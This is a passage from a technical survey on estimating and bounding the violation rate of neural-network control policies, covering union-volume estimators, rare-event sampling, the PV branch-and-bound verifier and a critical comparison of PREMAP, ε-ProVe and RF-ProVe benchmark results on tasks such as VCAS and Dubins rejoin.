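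In a first round, VolCE estimates every volume with a small sample. In a second round, it gives each polytope a number of points proportional to its estimated volume, up to 40 times the original number. A polytope with at least half the volume of the largest one gets the maximum. One with less than $1/80$ of that volume keeps its first estimate. Ge and colleagues tested this on random formulas:

| Inputs | Polytopes | Full sample for every polytope (seconds) | Two rounds (seconds) | Exact volumes (seconds) |
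|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 214 | 31 | 2.9 | 72 |
| 8 | 480 | 79 | 6.3 | 259 |
| 15 | 1,710 | 2,959 | 189 | not reported |
| 20 | 8,095 | over an hour | 2,283 | not reported |

The two rounds used 93 to 97% fewer points, and the result usually changed by less than 5%. For the two formulas with eight inputs, the totals were within 2.3% of the exact volumes.

### When pieces overlap

RF-ProVe takes its boxes from many trees, so the boxes can overlap. In the two-unit network, the boxes $[3/4, 1] \times [0, 1]$ and $[5/8, 1] \times [0, 1/8]$ contain only unsafe states. Their areas are $16/64$ and $3/64$, which add up to $19/64$. But they share the box $[3/4, 1] \times [0, 1/8]$, which has area $2/64$, so their union has area $17/64$.

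Subtracting the overlap is easy for two boxes. For more, the inclusion-exclusion formula adds the individual volumes, subtracts the overlaps of all pairs, adds those of all triples, and so on. With $M$ boxes this gives $2^M - 1$ terms, or about $9 \times 10^{40}$ for the 136 boxes that RF-ProVe returned on the rejoining task. A program can skip empty overlaps, but boxes from different trees that cover the same region will have many nonempty ones. Stopping early doesn't help much. For 20 identical boxes of volume 1, the running totals begin 20, −170, 970, although the volume of the union is 1.

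Exact methods that avoid inclusion-exclusion work well when there are few inputs. Computing the volume of a union of boxes is known as Klee's measure problem. *Approximating the volume of unions and intersections of high-dimensional geometric objects* (Bringmann and Friedrich, 2008) cites an algorithm by Mark Overmars and Chee-Keng Yap that takes time of order $M^{n/2} \log M$ for $M$ boxes with $n$ inputs. For 136 boxes, $M^{n/2}$ is about 340 million with eight inputs, which is manageable, but about $2 \times 10^{21}$ with 20 inputs.

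Some exponential growth is probably unavoidable, because Bringmann and Friedrich prove that the problem is #P-hard when the number of inputs can vary. They turn a formula such as "($a$ or $b$) and ($b$ or $c$)" into boxes with one corner at the origin. Each clause gives a box with side length 1 for every variable in the clause and 2 for every other variable. The two boxes here are $[0,1] \times [0,1] \times [0,2]$ and $[0,2] \times [0,1] \times [0,1]$. Each box consists of unit cubes, one for each assignment that makes its clause false. The union has volume 3, so three of the eight assignments violate the formula and five satisfy it. A fast algorithm for computing the volume of a union of boxes could therefore be used to count the solutions of any formula of this kind, which is #P-hard.

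### The Karp–Luby estimator

Richard Karp and Michael Luby published a randomised method in 1983 that avoids this growth. It needs the volume of each body, a way to draw uniform points from it, and a test of whether a point lies inside it. With the bodies in a fixed order, the method works as follows:

1. Add up the volumes $V_1, \dots, V_M$ to get a total $S$.
2. Choose body $i$ with probability $V_i/S$, and draw a uniform random point from it.
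3. Accept the point if no earlier body contains it.
4. Repeat this many times, and multiply $S$ by the share of accepted points.

A point that lies in several bodies can be drawn from any of them in step 2, but step 3 accepts it only if it was drawn from the first. Each part of the union therefore counts once, and the probability of acceptance is the volume of the union divided by $S$.

For the two boxes, the program chooses the tall box with probability $16/19$ and accepts every point from it. It chooses the flat box with probability $3/19$, and accepts a third of its points, those with $x_1 < 3/4$. The overall probability of acceptance is

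$$\frac{16}{19} + \frac{3}{19} \cdot \frac{1}{3} = \frac{17}{19},$$

and $\frac{19}{64} \cdot \frac{17}{19} = \frac{17}{64}$.

With 10,000 draws, the relative standard error is 0.34%, compared with 1.7% for the same number of points drawn from the whole square. The gap is wider for smaller regions. The largest of the $M$ bodies has a volume of at least $S/M$, and the union is at least as large as that body, so the probability of acceptance is at least $1/M$. A relative standard error of 10% therefore takes at most $100(M-1)$ draws, even if the union fills only a billionth of the domain.

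Checking all earlier bodies in step 3 can take up to $M - 1$ tests per point. Bringmann and Friedrich use a later variant by Karp, Luby and Neal Madras that needs fewer. After drawing a point, the program picks bodies at random until it finds one that contains the point. If $k$ of the $M$ bodies contain it, this takes $M/k$ tries on average. Over all draws, the average number of tries is $M$ times the union's volume divided by $S$. For the two boxes, this average is $34/19$, because a draw lands in the overlap with probability $4/19$ and then needs one try, while other draws need two on average.

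If the volumes are exact and the points are uniform, $8 \ln(8)(1+\varepsilon)M/\varepsilon^2$ tries are enough to estimate the true volume within a factor of $1 \pm \varepsilon$ with probability at least $3/4$. For 136 boxes and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, that is about 249,000 tries. Taking the median of 19 independent runs raises the probability above 99%.

### Approximate volumes and imperfect samplers

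For general polytopes with many inputs, both the volumes and the random points are only approximate. The guarantee of Bringmann and Friedrich still holds if the relative error of each volume and the error of the sampling density are at most $\varepsilon^2/(47M)$. The membership test may also be wrong on a small share of each body, up to $\varepsilon^2/(47M^2)$. For 100 polytopes and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, each volume has to be accurate to about two parts in a million. Compared with an accuracy of 10%, a random estimate would need about two billion times as many points. Bringmann and Friedrich put the total for convex bodies at the order of

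$$\frac{M^3 n^3}{\varepsilon^4}\Big(n + \frac{1}{\varepsilon^2}\Big)$$

membership tests, ignoring logarithms. With ten inputs, this is about $10^{15}$.

The condition on the volumes is much stricter than necessary. Let $s_i$ be the share of body $i$ that no earlier body covers. If the program uses estimates $V_i'$ in place of the true volumes $V_i$, the average result of the Karp–Luby method is $\sum_i V_i' s_i$, while the true volume of the union is $\sum_i V_i s_i$. If every estimate is within 1% of the true volume of its body, the average result is within 1% of the true volume of the union. For up to about ten inputs, the program can compute the volumes of the bodies exactly.

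Errors in the random points are harder to control. *Estimating the Volume of a Union of Convex Bodies* illustrates this with a "sunflower", a family of bodies that share a core and have one separate petal each. Suppose there are 100 bodies and each petal has 1% of the core's volume, so the union is twice as large as the core. For each body, a sampler that never picks points from the petal is still within 1% of uniform in total variation distance, meaning that its probability for any set is off by at most 0.01. But all the sampled points then lie in the core that the bodies share, so the program's estimate is about half the true volume.

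The paper proves that no algorithm can avoid such failures if it has only approximate samples and volumes. A program that can read the polytopes' inequalities has more information. The sunflower in the proof also needs nearly as many inputs as petals. With eight inputs it has nine petals, and if each has 1% of the core's volume, together they add only 9%.

Real random walks reach the petals, though perhaps too rarely. The paper tests ttc, the program from *Efficient Volume Computation for SMT Formulas*, which splits a formula's solutions into overlapping polytopes and estimates the volume of their union. To sample each point, ttc takes 1,000 hit-and-run steps per input, regardless of the polytope's shape. On 26 unions of boxes and 20 sunflowers, its error tended to grow as the boxes got thinner and the sunflowers had more petals, and on some instances it exceeded the 20% target.

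Alpona, the algorithm that *Estimating the Volume of a Union of Convex Bodies* proposes instead, requires a sampler whose density is within a factor of $1 \pm \eta$ of uniform everywhere except on a share $\beta$ of each body. If $\eta$ is of order $\varepsilon$ and $\beta$ of order $\varepsilon/M$, the exceptional parts of all bodies together fill only a share of order $\varepsilon$ of the union. For a body that contains a ball of radius $r$ and fits inside one of radius $R$, hit-and-run achieves this after a number of steps of order

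$$n^2 \frac{R^2}{r^2}\Big(n \log\frac{R}{d_0} + \log\frac{1}{\eta\beta}\Big),$$

where $d_0$ is the distance from the starting point to the boundary. The number of bodies enters only through the logarithm of $1/\beta$.

Alpona processes the bodies one at a time and keeps a set of points with a fixed average density. When a new body arrives, it deletes the stored points inside that body and adds new ones there. With 6,400 points per unit of area, the tall box in the example gets 1,600 points on average. When the flat box arrives, Alpona deletes about 200 of them and adds 300. Dividing the resulting 1,700 points by 6,400 gives an estimated area of $17/64$ for the union. If the set becomes too large, Alpona deletes each point with probability $1/2$ and halves the density.

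### Running the policy on random states

None of this is necessary if the only aim is to estimate the violation rate. A program can draw $N$ uniform random states from the domain, run the policy on each, and divide the number of unsafe actions by $N$. If the true rate is $p$, the standard error of this estimate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}.$$

For the two-unit network, $p = 5/16$, and 10,000 samples give a standard error of 0.0046. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, or about 0.9 percentage points. It relies on the estimate being roughly normally distributed. Hoeffding's inequality doesn't need this assumption. It states that the estimate $\hat p$ satisfies

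$$\Pr(|\hat p - p| \ge t) \le 2e^{-2Nt^2}$$

for any $p$ and $N$. For 10,000 samples, this gives an interval of 1.4 percentage points either way at 95% confidence.

The number of inputs appears in neither formula. Each sample is either safe or unsafe, so only the probability $p$ matters, whether the policy has two inputs or 784 and whether its unsafe region is one polytope or a billion thin ones. The method also works for tanh units and curved safety conditions. Larger networks take longer to run but don't need more samples for the same accuracy.

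The "curse of dimensionality" that Zhang and colleagues describe in their survey of solution counting doesn't contradict this. It makes direct sampling of a single polytope expensive because the polytope's share of the surrounding box, $p$, shrinks as the number of inputs grows. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors*, note that the number of samples needed for a fixed relative error is roughly proportional to $1/p$. For a relative error of 10% at 95% confidence, the normal approximation gives

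$$N = \frac{1.96^2}{0.1^2} \cdot \frac{1-p}{p}.$$

The table compares this with the sample sizes at which Hoeffding's inequality and the Chernoff bound guarantee the same accuracy. Both inequalities hold for any $N$.

| Violation rate | Normal approximation | Chernoff | Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5/16$ | 845 | 3,542 | 1,889 |
| $10^{-2}$ | 38,000 | 111,000 | 1.8 million |
| $10^{-4}$ | 3.8 million | 11 million | $1.8 \times 10^{10}$ |
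| $10^{-6}$ | $3.8 \times 10^8$ | $1.1 \times 10^9$ | $1.8 \times 10^{14}$ |

Hoeffding's inequality is a poor choice for rare violations because it doesn't use the fact that the variance is small when $p$ is small. An engineer who only wants to show that the rate is below $10^{-6}$ needs fewer samples. Three million random states with no violations are enough for 95% confidence, but if the true rate is close to $10^{-6}$, a sample of that size will probably contain violations.

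### Estimating rare violations

Multilevel splitting breaks one rare event into a series of more common ones. It needs a score that rises as the policy gets closer to a violation. In the two-unit network, this can be the score for driving forward. For $0 \le s \le 1$, that score is at least $1 - s$ on an area of

$$\frac{s}{2} + \frac{s^2}{4},$$

which gives $5/16$ for $s = 1/2$. If the action of stopping had a score of 0.999998 instead of $1/2$, the violation rate would be about $10^{-6}$.

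The program first draws states from the whole square and finds the score that a tenth of them exceed, about 0.817. It keeps that tenth, copies those states, and moves the copies by a random walk that rejects any step to a score below 0.817. A tenth of the resulting states score above about 0.980, and a tenth of the next generation score above 0.998. After six such levels, the estimated rate is $0.1^6 = 10^{-6}$.

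If the states at each level were independent, a relative error of 10% at 95% confidence would take about 21,000 states per level, or 124,000 in total, compared with 380 million for direct sampling. The walks add to this total because every step runs the policy once. Stefan Webb and colleagues applied an adaptive form of the method to neural networks to measure how robust the networks' predictions are to random perturbations.

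Splitting can miss violations that lie in a narrow spike of the score surrounded by states with low scores. The early levels will probably discard every state near the spike, so the walks gather around other peaks and the estimate is too low.

Importance sampling draws more states from the dangerous area and gives each a smaller weight. If states normally have density $f$ and the program draws them from $\tilde f$, it weights each violation by $f(x)/\tilde f(x)$, which keeps the average correct. For example, suppose a policy has one input with a standard normal distribution and is unsafe when $x \ge 5$. The probability of this is $2.9 \times 10^{-7}$, so direct sampling needs about 1.3 billion states for a relative error of 10% at 95% confidence. If the program shifts the distribution to centre it at 5, about 2,200 states are enough.

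The shifted distribution must cover every unsafe area. If the policy is also unsafe when $x \le -5$, the true probability doubles, but a distribution centred at 5 almost never samples that region. The program would return half the true value with an apparently small error.

Bai and colleagues deal with this for ReLU networks and random forests with normally distributed inputs. They find the most likely unsafe state by mixed-integer programming, using binary variables for the on/off states of the ReLU units. They then exclude the half-space beyond that state and repeat the search until no unsafe states remain. They sample from an equal mixture of normal distributions centred at the states found. They prove that, as the threshold for an unsafe output rises, the probability of an unsafe output falls exponentially, while the squared relative error per sample grows at most polynomially.

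For a classifier with ten inputs and two layers of 20 units, this search found 217 such states. In a two-input test with a single cluster of unsafe states, the relative error per sample rose from 2.5 to 10 as violations became rarer, compared with a rise from 5 to 55 for uniform samples from a surrounding box. The mixed-integer search can take exponential time in large networks, and the method needs access to the weights.

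When the states are uniform, outer polytopes can also reduce the number of samples needed. They contain every unsafe state, so we can sample only inside them and multiply the unsafe share by their total volume. With both inputs halved, the outer polytopes of the two-unit network have area $5/12$, and three quarters of that area is unsafe. Estimating the unsafe area to within a relative error of 10% then takes 128 samples instead of 845. With an outer set 25% larger than the unsafe region, it takes 96 samples, even at a violation rate of $10^{-6}$. The method requires accurate volumes and uniform points from the polytopes, and computing a tight outer approximation of such a small region may take far longer than the sampling.

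### Bounds that hold with certainty

All these estimates have some probability of being wrong. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2024) presents PV, an algorithm that computes guaranteed lower and upper bounds on the probability of an unsafe output. Like the faster version of the exact count, PV uses linear bounds on the network's output to prove boxes safe or unsafe. It adds the probability of each unsafe box to the lower bound and subtracts that of each safe box from the upper bound, which starts at 1. It splits the remaining boxes, starting with the most probable.

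On the two-unit network, PV can make the same cuts as the exact counting procedure. If its output bounds decide every box that lies entirely on one side of the boundary, the first two cuts place the violation rate between 25% and 50%. Each further round halves this range, and after eight rounds the rate is between 31.20% and 31.30%. A user can stop at any point and still have valid bounds. PV can prove that one policy has a lower violation rate than another as soon as their ranges no longer overlap.

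The inputs don't have to be uniformly distributed. PV only needs the probability of each box, which is a product for independent inputs and is easy to compute for mixtures of such distributions. If the inputs follow a correlated normal distribution, the program can write them as a linear function of independent ones and add that function to the network as a first layer. If the inputs are unbounded, PV limits them to a finite range and enlarges it until the probability of falling outside is negligible.

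Boetius and colleagues prove that the two bounds converge to the true probability if an output exactly on the safety threshold has probability zero. The proof requires a splitting rule that eventually splits every input. Their fastest rule doesn't meet this condition, but a variant that regularly splits the longest side does, and it performs about as well. The implementation doesn't account for rounding errors, so its bounds are slightly less certain than the proof implies.

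On a set of small networks that make decisions about people, PV took a median of 4 seconds, compared with 44 for FairSquare, an older sound verifier, on the problems that both solved. In a robustness study on aircraft networks, PV took 21 seconds on average, compared with a reported 33 minutes for another sound tool. On a harder benchmark with one to eight inputs, PV solved seven of eight problems within an hour.

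For a policy that is safe by a wide margin, such a method can take much less computation than sampling. If the linear bounds prove the whole domain safe using a few boxes, the violation rate is exactly zero, which random sampling cannot prove. A policy whose unsafe region has a long boundary is harder, because many boxes stay undecided.

### What polytopes add to a sampled rate

A sampled violation rate of 31% doesn't show where the violations are. The program can store the unsafe states it finds, but these don't determine whether the states between them are safe. Proved inner and outer polytopes can be used to answer questions about whole sets of states, and their exact volumes give sound bounds on the rate.

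Polytopes also remain valid when the distribution of states changes, so the network does not have to be analysed again. Suppose large values of $x_1$ become more common for the two-unit network, with density $2x_1$ instead of 1. Integrating this density over the same three polytopes gives $1/3 + 3/32 + 3/32 = 25/48$, so the probability of an unsafe action rises from 31% to 52%.

We can also reuse stored random states by giving each a weight of $2x_1$. This works less well if the new distribution is concentrated in a small part of the domain. For example, if the robot spends all its time in the square $[0.74, 0.76] \times [0.49, 0.51]$, only about four of 10,000 uniform samples fall there. Half of this square is unsafe, which follows directly from the inequality $x_1 \ge 3/4$. But if the policy is still available, running it on about 400 new states from the square would estimate this fraction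 to within five percentage points at 95% confidence.

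## Accuracy and cost measured side by side

In their RF-ProVe paper, Marzari and colleagues compared PREMAP, ε-ProVe and RF-ProVe on the same four control tasks. For one task, aircraft collision avoidance, they also report results for the exact backward method. The July 2026 survey by Marzari and colleagues reprints the coverage, error and time from that experiment, so its table is not independent confirmation of the one in the earlier paper.

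### The four tasks

Zhang and colleagues had assembled these tasks to test PREMAP. VCAS advises a pilot whether to climb or descend when another aircraft approaches. The other three networks balance a pole on a cart (Cartpole), land a spacecraft (Lunar Lander) and steer an aircraft back to its leader (Dubins rejoin).

| Task | Inputs | Hidden units | States to find |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCAS (nine networks) | 4, one of them fixed | 21 | "clear of conflict" has the highest of nine scores |
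| Cartpole | 4 | 2 × 64 | "push left" scores at least as high as "push right" |
| Lunar Lander | 8 | 2 × 64 | "fire main engine" has the highest of four scores |
| Dubins rejoin | 8 | 2 × 256 | the first of four rudder options and the first of four throttle options both win |

Each domain is a box. For Cartpole, the cart's position runs from −1 to 1, its velocity from 0 to 2, the pole's angle from −0.2 to 0 and its angular velocity from −2 to 0.

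The survey calls the resulting sets unsafe, but the actions are not forbidden. For example, a lander that is falling fast should fire its main engine. The methods work the same way for desired and forbidden actions, so the results still apply to unsafe regions. Below, the target region is the set of states to find, and the error is the percentage of the returned volume that lies outside the target region.

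### The results

| Task | Method | Polytopes | Coverage | Error | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCAS | Exact | 131 | 100% | 0% | 6,352.21 |
| VCAS | PREMAP | 15 | 90.8% | 0% | 12.8 |
| VCAS | ε-ProVe | 122 | 90.48% | 0.02% | 0.65 |
| VCAS | RF-ProVe | 15 | 90.5% | 0.06% | 0.3 |
| Cartpole | PREMAP | 66 | 75.5% | 0% | 32.37 |
| Cartpole | ε-ProVe | 72 | 76.47% | 0.27% | 2 |
| Cartpole | RF-ProVe | 22 | 76.8% | 0.3% | 4.5 |
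| Lunar Lander | PREMAP | 97 | 75.1% | 0% | 85.42 |
| Lunar Lander | ε-ProVe | 440 | 76.51% | 0.5% | 12.2 |
| Lunar Lander | RF-ProVe | 42 | 75.63% | 0.3% | 59 |
| Dubins rejoin | PREMAP | 1,002 | 78.7% | 0% | 656.47 |
| Dubins rejoin | ε-ProVe | 4,929 | 85.02% | 0.3% | 260.23 |
| Dubins rejoin | RF-ProVe | 136 | 90.08% | 0.3% | 66 |

Marzari and colleagues used a desktop computer with an RTX 2070 graphics card and an i7-9700K processor. The VCAS figures average the results over the nine networks, and the RF-ProVe figures average them over three random starts. The target coverage was 90% for VCAS and Dubins rejoin and 75% for the other two tasks. RF-ProVe's settings allowed an error of 0.5% at 99.9% confidence.

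The exact method has no results for the last three tasks because it can't handle networks of that size. PREMAP and ε-ProVe both missed the 90% target on Dubins rejoin, apparently for different reasons.

PREMAP probably reached a limit on the number of splits. It starts with one polytope, and each pass splits one into two. Zhang and colleagues set a limit of 1,000 passes in their experiments, and their pseudocode continues while the pass counter is at most the limit. If the counter starts at zero, PREMAP makes 1,001 passes and ends with exactly 1,002 polytopes. More passes would have covered more of the region, but slowly. In Zhang and colleagues' own run, 677 polytopes covered 75.0%, so the next 325 added only 3.7 percentage points. Even if that rate held, reaching 90% would take about 1,000 more polytopes and another 11 minutes.

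ε-ProVe ran into memory problems. The finished boxes can't have caused them, since 4,929 boxes with 16 numbers each take up only about 0.6 megabytes. The undecided boxes and their sample points are a likelier cause. At 3,500 points per box, the points for 100,000 undecided boxes would fill 11 gigabytes, more than the card's 8, if the program held them all at once.

### How accurate the coverage figures are

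For each approximate method, Marzari and colleagues estimated the volume of each target region from 10,000 random states, although for VCAS they could have computed the true volume from the available exact polytopes. The resulting error in coverage depends on how much of the domain the target region fills and on whether the same points are used to estimate both volumes in the ratio.

RF-ProVe looks at the sampled states in the target region and counts how many of them lie in its boxes. If the region fills a share $p$ of the domain, about $10{,}000\,p$ sampled states fall in it, and a coverage of $c$ has a standard error of

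$$\sqrt{\frac{c(1-c)}{10{,}000\,p}}.$$

If the approximation's volume is known and the sample only provides the volume of the target region, the standard error is approximately

$$c\,\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{10{,}000\,p}}.$$

The error in coverage is usually larger when the two volumes are estimated from different points, because an overestimate of the region's volume then lowers the coverage directly. When the same points are used for both volumes, much of this error cancels. The table gives the 95% margins in percentage points.

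| Share of the domain | 75% coverage, same points | 75% coverage, separate volumes | 90% coverage, same points | 90% coverage, separate volumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.2 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| 10% | 2.7 | 4.4 | 1.9 | 5.3 |
| 1% | 8.5 | 14.6 | 5.9 | 17.6 |

Suppose each target region fills half of its domain. The largest gap in coverage is then 1.3 points on Cartpole and 1.4 on Lunar Lander, while a difference between two independent runs has a margin of at least 1.7 points. Averaging three RF-ProVe runs reduces the margin to about 1.4 points, which is still too large to establish a difference. On VCAS, the average over nine networks is more precise, but the gap of 0.3 points is also within the margin.

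The gaps on Dubins rejoin are much larger. RF-ProVe's lead of 11.4 points over PREMAP exceeds the margin if the target region fills at least 1% of the domain when the methods are compared on the same points, or at least 4% when their volumes are estimated separately. For its lead of 5.1 points over ε-ProVe, these thresholds rise to 3% and 19%. The ranking of the three methods on this task is therefore probably real, unless the target region is small.

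Even if measured perfectly, the final coverage of a run that reached its target mostly shows how far the last step overshot, because each program stops when its estimate passes 75% or 90%. This stopping rule also favours overestimates, since a program that checks repeatedly may pass the target by chance. RF-ProVe's 90.08% on Dubins rejoin therefore doesn't establish that it covered 90% of the region.

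The measured errors are also uncertain. If they come from the same 10,000 points, and the target region again fills half the domain, about 3,800 points fall in the boxes for Lunar Lander. An error of 0.5% then corresponds to 19 points and one of 0.3% to 11, a difference that can easily arise by chance. When PREMAP splits on inputs, its 0% error doesn't have this uncertainty, because the linear bounds prove that its polytopes contain only target states.

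### How far to trust the times

With PREMAP, Marzari and colleagues obtained the same numbers of polytopes as Zhang and colleagues for VCAS, Cartpole and Lunar Lander, and the same coverage to a tenth of a percentage point. Their runs took 6 to 19% longer. The matching polytope counts and coverage suggest that both groups ran the same code with the same random seed, in which case the repeated runs are a check on the times but not on the sampling error.

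Small differences in time can be misleading. Zhang and colleagues report times of 72 and 50 seconds, a factor of 1.4 apart, for what appears to be the same outer approximation on Lunar Lander, with 90 polytopes and a ratio of about 1.25 in both cases. RF-ProVe's lead over PREMAP on the same task is about as large, at 59 seconds against 85. Its lead is more convincing on the other tasks, where PREMAP took 43 times as long on VCAS, 7 times as long on Cartpole and at least 10 times as long on Dubins rejoin.

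Marzari and colleagues also tested PREMAP rather than the faster PREMAP2, which Björklund and colleagues had released in May 2025 and which the RF-ProVe paper cites. A program only 1.5 times faster than PREMAP would be faster than RF-ProVe on Lunar Lander.

### Where the ranking reverses

ε-ProVe was more than twice as fast as RF-ProVe on Cartpole and almost five times as fast on Lunar Lander, where it also reached slightly higher coverage. On VCAS, PREMAP needed no more polytopes than RF-ProVe. These results come from the RF-ProVe paper's own table, and they contradict part of its claim that RF-ProVe matches or exceeds the other methods' coverage on every task with significantly fewer polytopes and less computing time.

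On Lunar Lander, the choice between the two statistical methods depends on how someone will use the boxes. ε-ProVe produced 440 non-overlapping boxes in 12 seconds. RF-ProVe took 59 seconds to produce 42 boxes, which are easier to read. Most of the extra time went into testing candidate boxes on new points.

The number of polytopes isn't quite a like-for-like measure either, because some polytopes take more numbers to store than others. Marzari and colleagues write that all four methods return boxes, but the exact method and PREMAP return general polytopes. On VCAS, which has four inputs, PREMAP and RF-ProVe both returned 15 pieces. A box with four inputs takes 8 numbers to store. Each of PREMAP's polytopes also has up to eight slanted faces with five numbers each, which brings its total to as many as 48.

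On Cartpole, PREMAP needed three times as many pieces as RF-ProVe, even though its pieces have slanted faces. This is probably because PREMAP has to prove every piece. Its linear bounds are loose over a large part of the domain, so it keeps splitting even regions where the network always picks the same action. RF-ProVe can accept a large box in such a region after testing it on random points. The permitted error of 0.5% probably explains little of the difference, since it barely raised the coverage of boxes on the two-unit network.

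All the figures above are for inner approximations. The ranking on Dubins rejoin changes if the goal is an upper limit on the region's size. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, PREMAP took 41.5 seconds to compute an outer approximation that was about 24% too large. RF-ProVe took 66 seconds to compute its boxes, which give no upper limit. The two times come from different machines, but run times for the other PREMAP runs differed by less than 20% between the machines.

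Boetius and colleagues, who belong to neither group, report that their algorithm PV compares favourably with ε-ProVe in computing the violation rate, even though PV's bounds hold with certainty. A method with a statistical guarantee is therefore not always faster when the aim is to compute this rate rather than to produce a short list of boxes.

### PREMAP against INVPROP

Zhang and colleagues compared PREMAP with an updated version of INVPROP on the three controllers. They aimed for an inner coverage of at least 0.75 and an outer ratio of at most 1.25.

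| Task | Approximation | INVPROP polytopes | Coverage or ratio | Seconds | PREMAP polytopes | Coverage or ratio | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | inner | 81 | 0.760 | 19.8 | 25 | 0.766 | 13.3 |
| Cartpole | outer | 196 | 1.119 | 224.7 | 8 | 1.242 | 5.8 |
| Lunar Lander | inner | 256 | 0.756 | 325.2 | 12 | 0.759 | 8.1 |
| Lunar Lander | outer | 221 | 1.378 | 358.4 | 90 | 1.247 | 50.2 |
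| Dubins rejoin | inner | 295 | 0.441 | 360.7 | 20 | 0.765 | 12.7 |
| Dubins rejoin | outer | 205 | 1.876 | 361.2 | 13 | 1.232 | 8.8 |

INVPROP missed the target in three runs, each of which ended after about 360 seconds, which suggests a six-minute limit. Those times are therefore lower bounds on the time it needed to reach the target. On Cartpole, INVPROP's outer approximation was tighter than the target required, so the times of 224.7 and 5.8 seconds are for approximations of different accuracy. The inner results for Lunar Lander are the clearest evidence for PREMAP, because both programs reached almost the same coverage and PREMAP was 40 times faster.

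All these comparisons come from researchers who developed one of the competing methods. Marzari is the first author of the ε-ProVe and RF-ProVe papers and of the survey. Zhang and colleagues developed PREMAP, and Boetius and colleagues developed PV. The measurements can still be correct, but they may favor the developers' own methods, because developers know best how to tune their own program and they choose the tasks.

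Marzari and colleagues leave images out of the comparison, arguing that regions of pixel values mean little for safety and that PREMAP and ε-ProVe already struggle with Dubins rejoin. But PREMAP has handled networks with 784 inputs by splitting on ReLU units, at least for small changes to an image. RF-ProVe's boxes restrict at most five inputs, so they would probably cover very little of a region that depends on hundreds of pixels.

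### What each kind of method offers

The number of polytopes and the running time depend on the range of inputs and the choice of action, as well as on the number of inputs and the size of the network. When Zhang and colleagues widened the range of one position coordinate on Dubins rejoin from 0.2 to 0.4 and then to 0.6, the number of inner polytopes rose from 211 to 409 and then to 677, and the running time rose from 183 to 324 and then to 590 seconds. The choice of action can matter more. On VCAS, PREMAP's outer approximation for "clear of conflict" needed one polytope and one second on average, while the approximation for another action needed 191 polytopes and 108 seconds on one of the nine networks.

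The number of inner polytopes also depends on the target coverage. For Cartpole, which has a single output condition, it grows roughly in proportion to the target. For Dubins rejoin, which has six output conditions and a larger network, it rises steeply as the target approaches 100%.

| Method | Guarantee | Remaining error | What drives the cost | Largest demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact polytopes, backward method | The list is the whole region and nothing else | Rounding | Hidden units, since each one doubles the work | 3 varying inputs, 21 units |
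| Linear bounds (PREMAP, INVPROP) | With input splits, inner sets lie inside the region and outer sets contain it | Missed or surplus volume, and sampling error in the reported coverage | Unstable units, size of the domain, output conditions | 8 inputs with 2 × 256 units; 784 inputs for small changes to an image |
| Certain bounds on the rate (PV) | The rate lies between two numbers | The gap between the numbers, and rounding | Undecided boxes along the boundary | Seven of eight problems with 1 to 8 inputs |
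| Statistically tested boxes (ε-ProVe, RF-ProVe) | An impure box passes its test only with a small, chosen probability | Safe states inside boxes, missed parts of the region, lucky passes | Number of boxes tested, length of the boundary | 8 inputs with 2 × 256 units; 30 inputs on synthetic data |
| Random states | The rate lies in an interval with a chosen confidence | Sampling error, and no information about where the region is | How rare the violations are | No limit on the number of inputs |

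The synthetic test with 30 inputs was less demanding than the control tasks. It allowed an error of 5% instead of 0.5%, and Marzari and colleagues tested each box on only 200 new points.

For networks as small as these, a proof is often practical. PREMAP took 13 seconds on VCAS, 32 on Cartpole and 85 on Lunar Lander, which is short for a check before deployment. The speed of the statistical methods matters more on networks like the one for Dubins rejoin, or when a program has to repeat the analysis many times. For example, the training method in *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* repeats its search with tree boxes at regular intervals and calls the formal verifier only after several rounds without a new violation. An earlier method searched near individual states and could miss violations elsewhere, which led it to start the slow proof too early. With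 the boxes, certification took less time on every benchmark tested.

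## What the volume says about risk, and what it is used for

The violation rate is the probability of an unsafe action when every state in the domain is equally likely. A running policy visits some states often and others never, so the share of its decisions that are unsafe can be much higher or lower than this rate. Whether an unsafe decision causes harm depends on the steps that follow.

### A smaller region that fails more often

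Suppose one robot uses the two-unit network, whose unsafe region fills $5/16$ of the square and lies entirely in the right half. Another uses a policy that is unsafe only in the box $[0, 1/8] \times [0, 1/4]$, which has area $1/32$, a tenth as much. Both robots make 99% of their decisions in the left half and 1% in the right half, spread evenly within each half.

| Policy | Unsafe share of the square | Unsafe share of the left half | Unsafe share of the right half | Unsafe decisions |
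|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-unit network | 31.25% | 0% | 62.5% | 0.625% |
| Small box | 3.125% | 6.25% | 0% | 6.19% |

The policy with a tenth of the unsafe volume makes about ten times as many unsafe decisions. Measuring the volumes more accurately wouldn't change this.

In practice, the two robots would also visit different states. As Marzari and colleagues point out in their survey, a policy shapes the distribution of states it encounters. A robot that starts on the left and always turns back at $x_1 = 0.4$ never makes an unsafe decision, even if its policy is unsafe throughout the right half.

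Policies that rarely fail in tests can still have unsafe regions. In *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) trained more than 250 policies for each of two navigation tasks. They examined the five best on the simpler task, Particle World, where an agent must reach a target without hitting obstacles. None of the five collided in 100 random trials, but a verifier found unsafe states for all of them. A separate measurement gave collision rates between 0.21% and 0.62%. If these are shares of trials, the policies' chances of getting through 100 trials without a collision ranged from 54% to 81%.

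### The effect of units and domain

Changing an input from metres to centimetres multiplies the volumes of the unsafe region and of the domain by the same factor, so the violation rate stays the same. A nonlinear change of units stretches some parts of the domain more than others. If $g(x_1)$ is an increasing function that replaces $x_1$, the new rate is

$$\frac{\int_U g'(x_1)\,dx}{\int_X g'(x_1)\,dx}.$$

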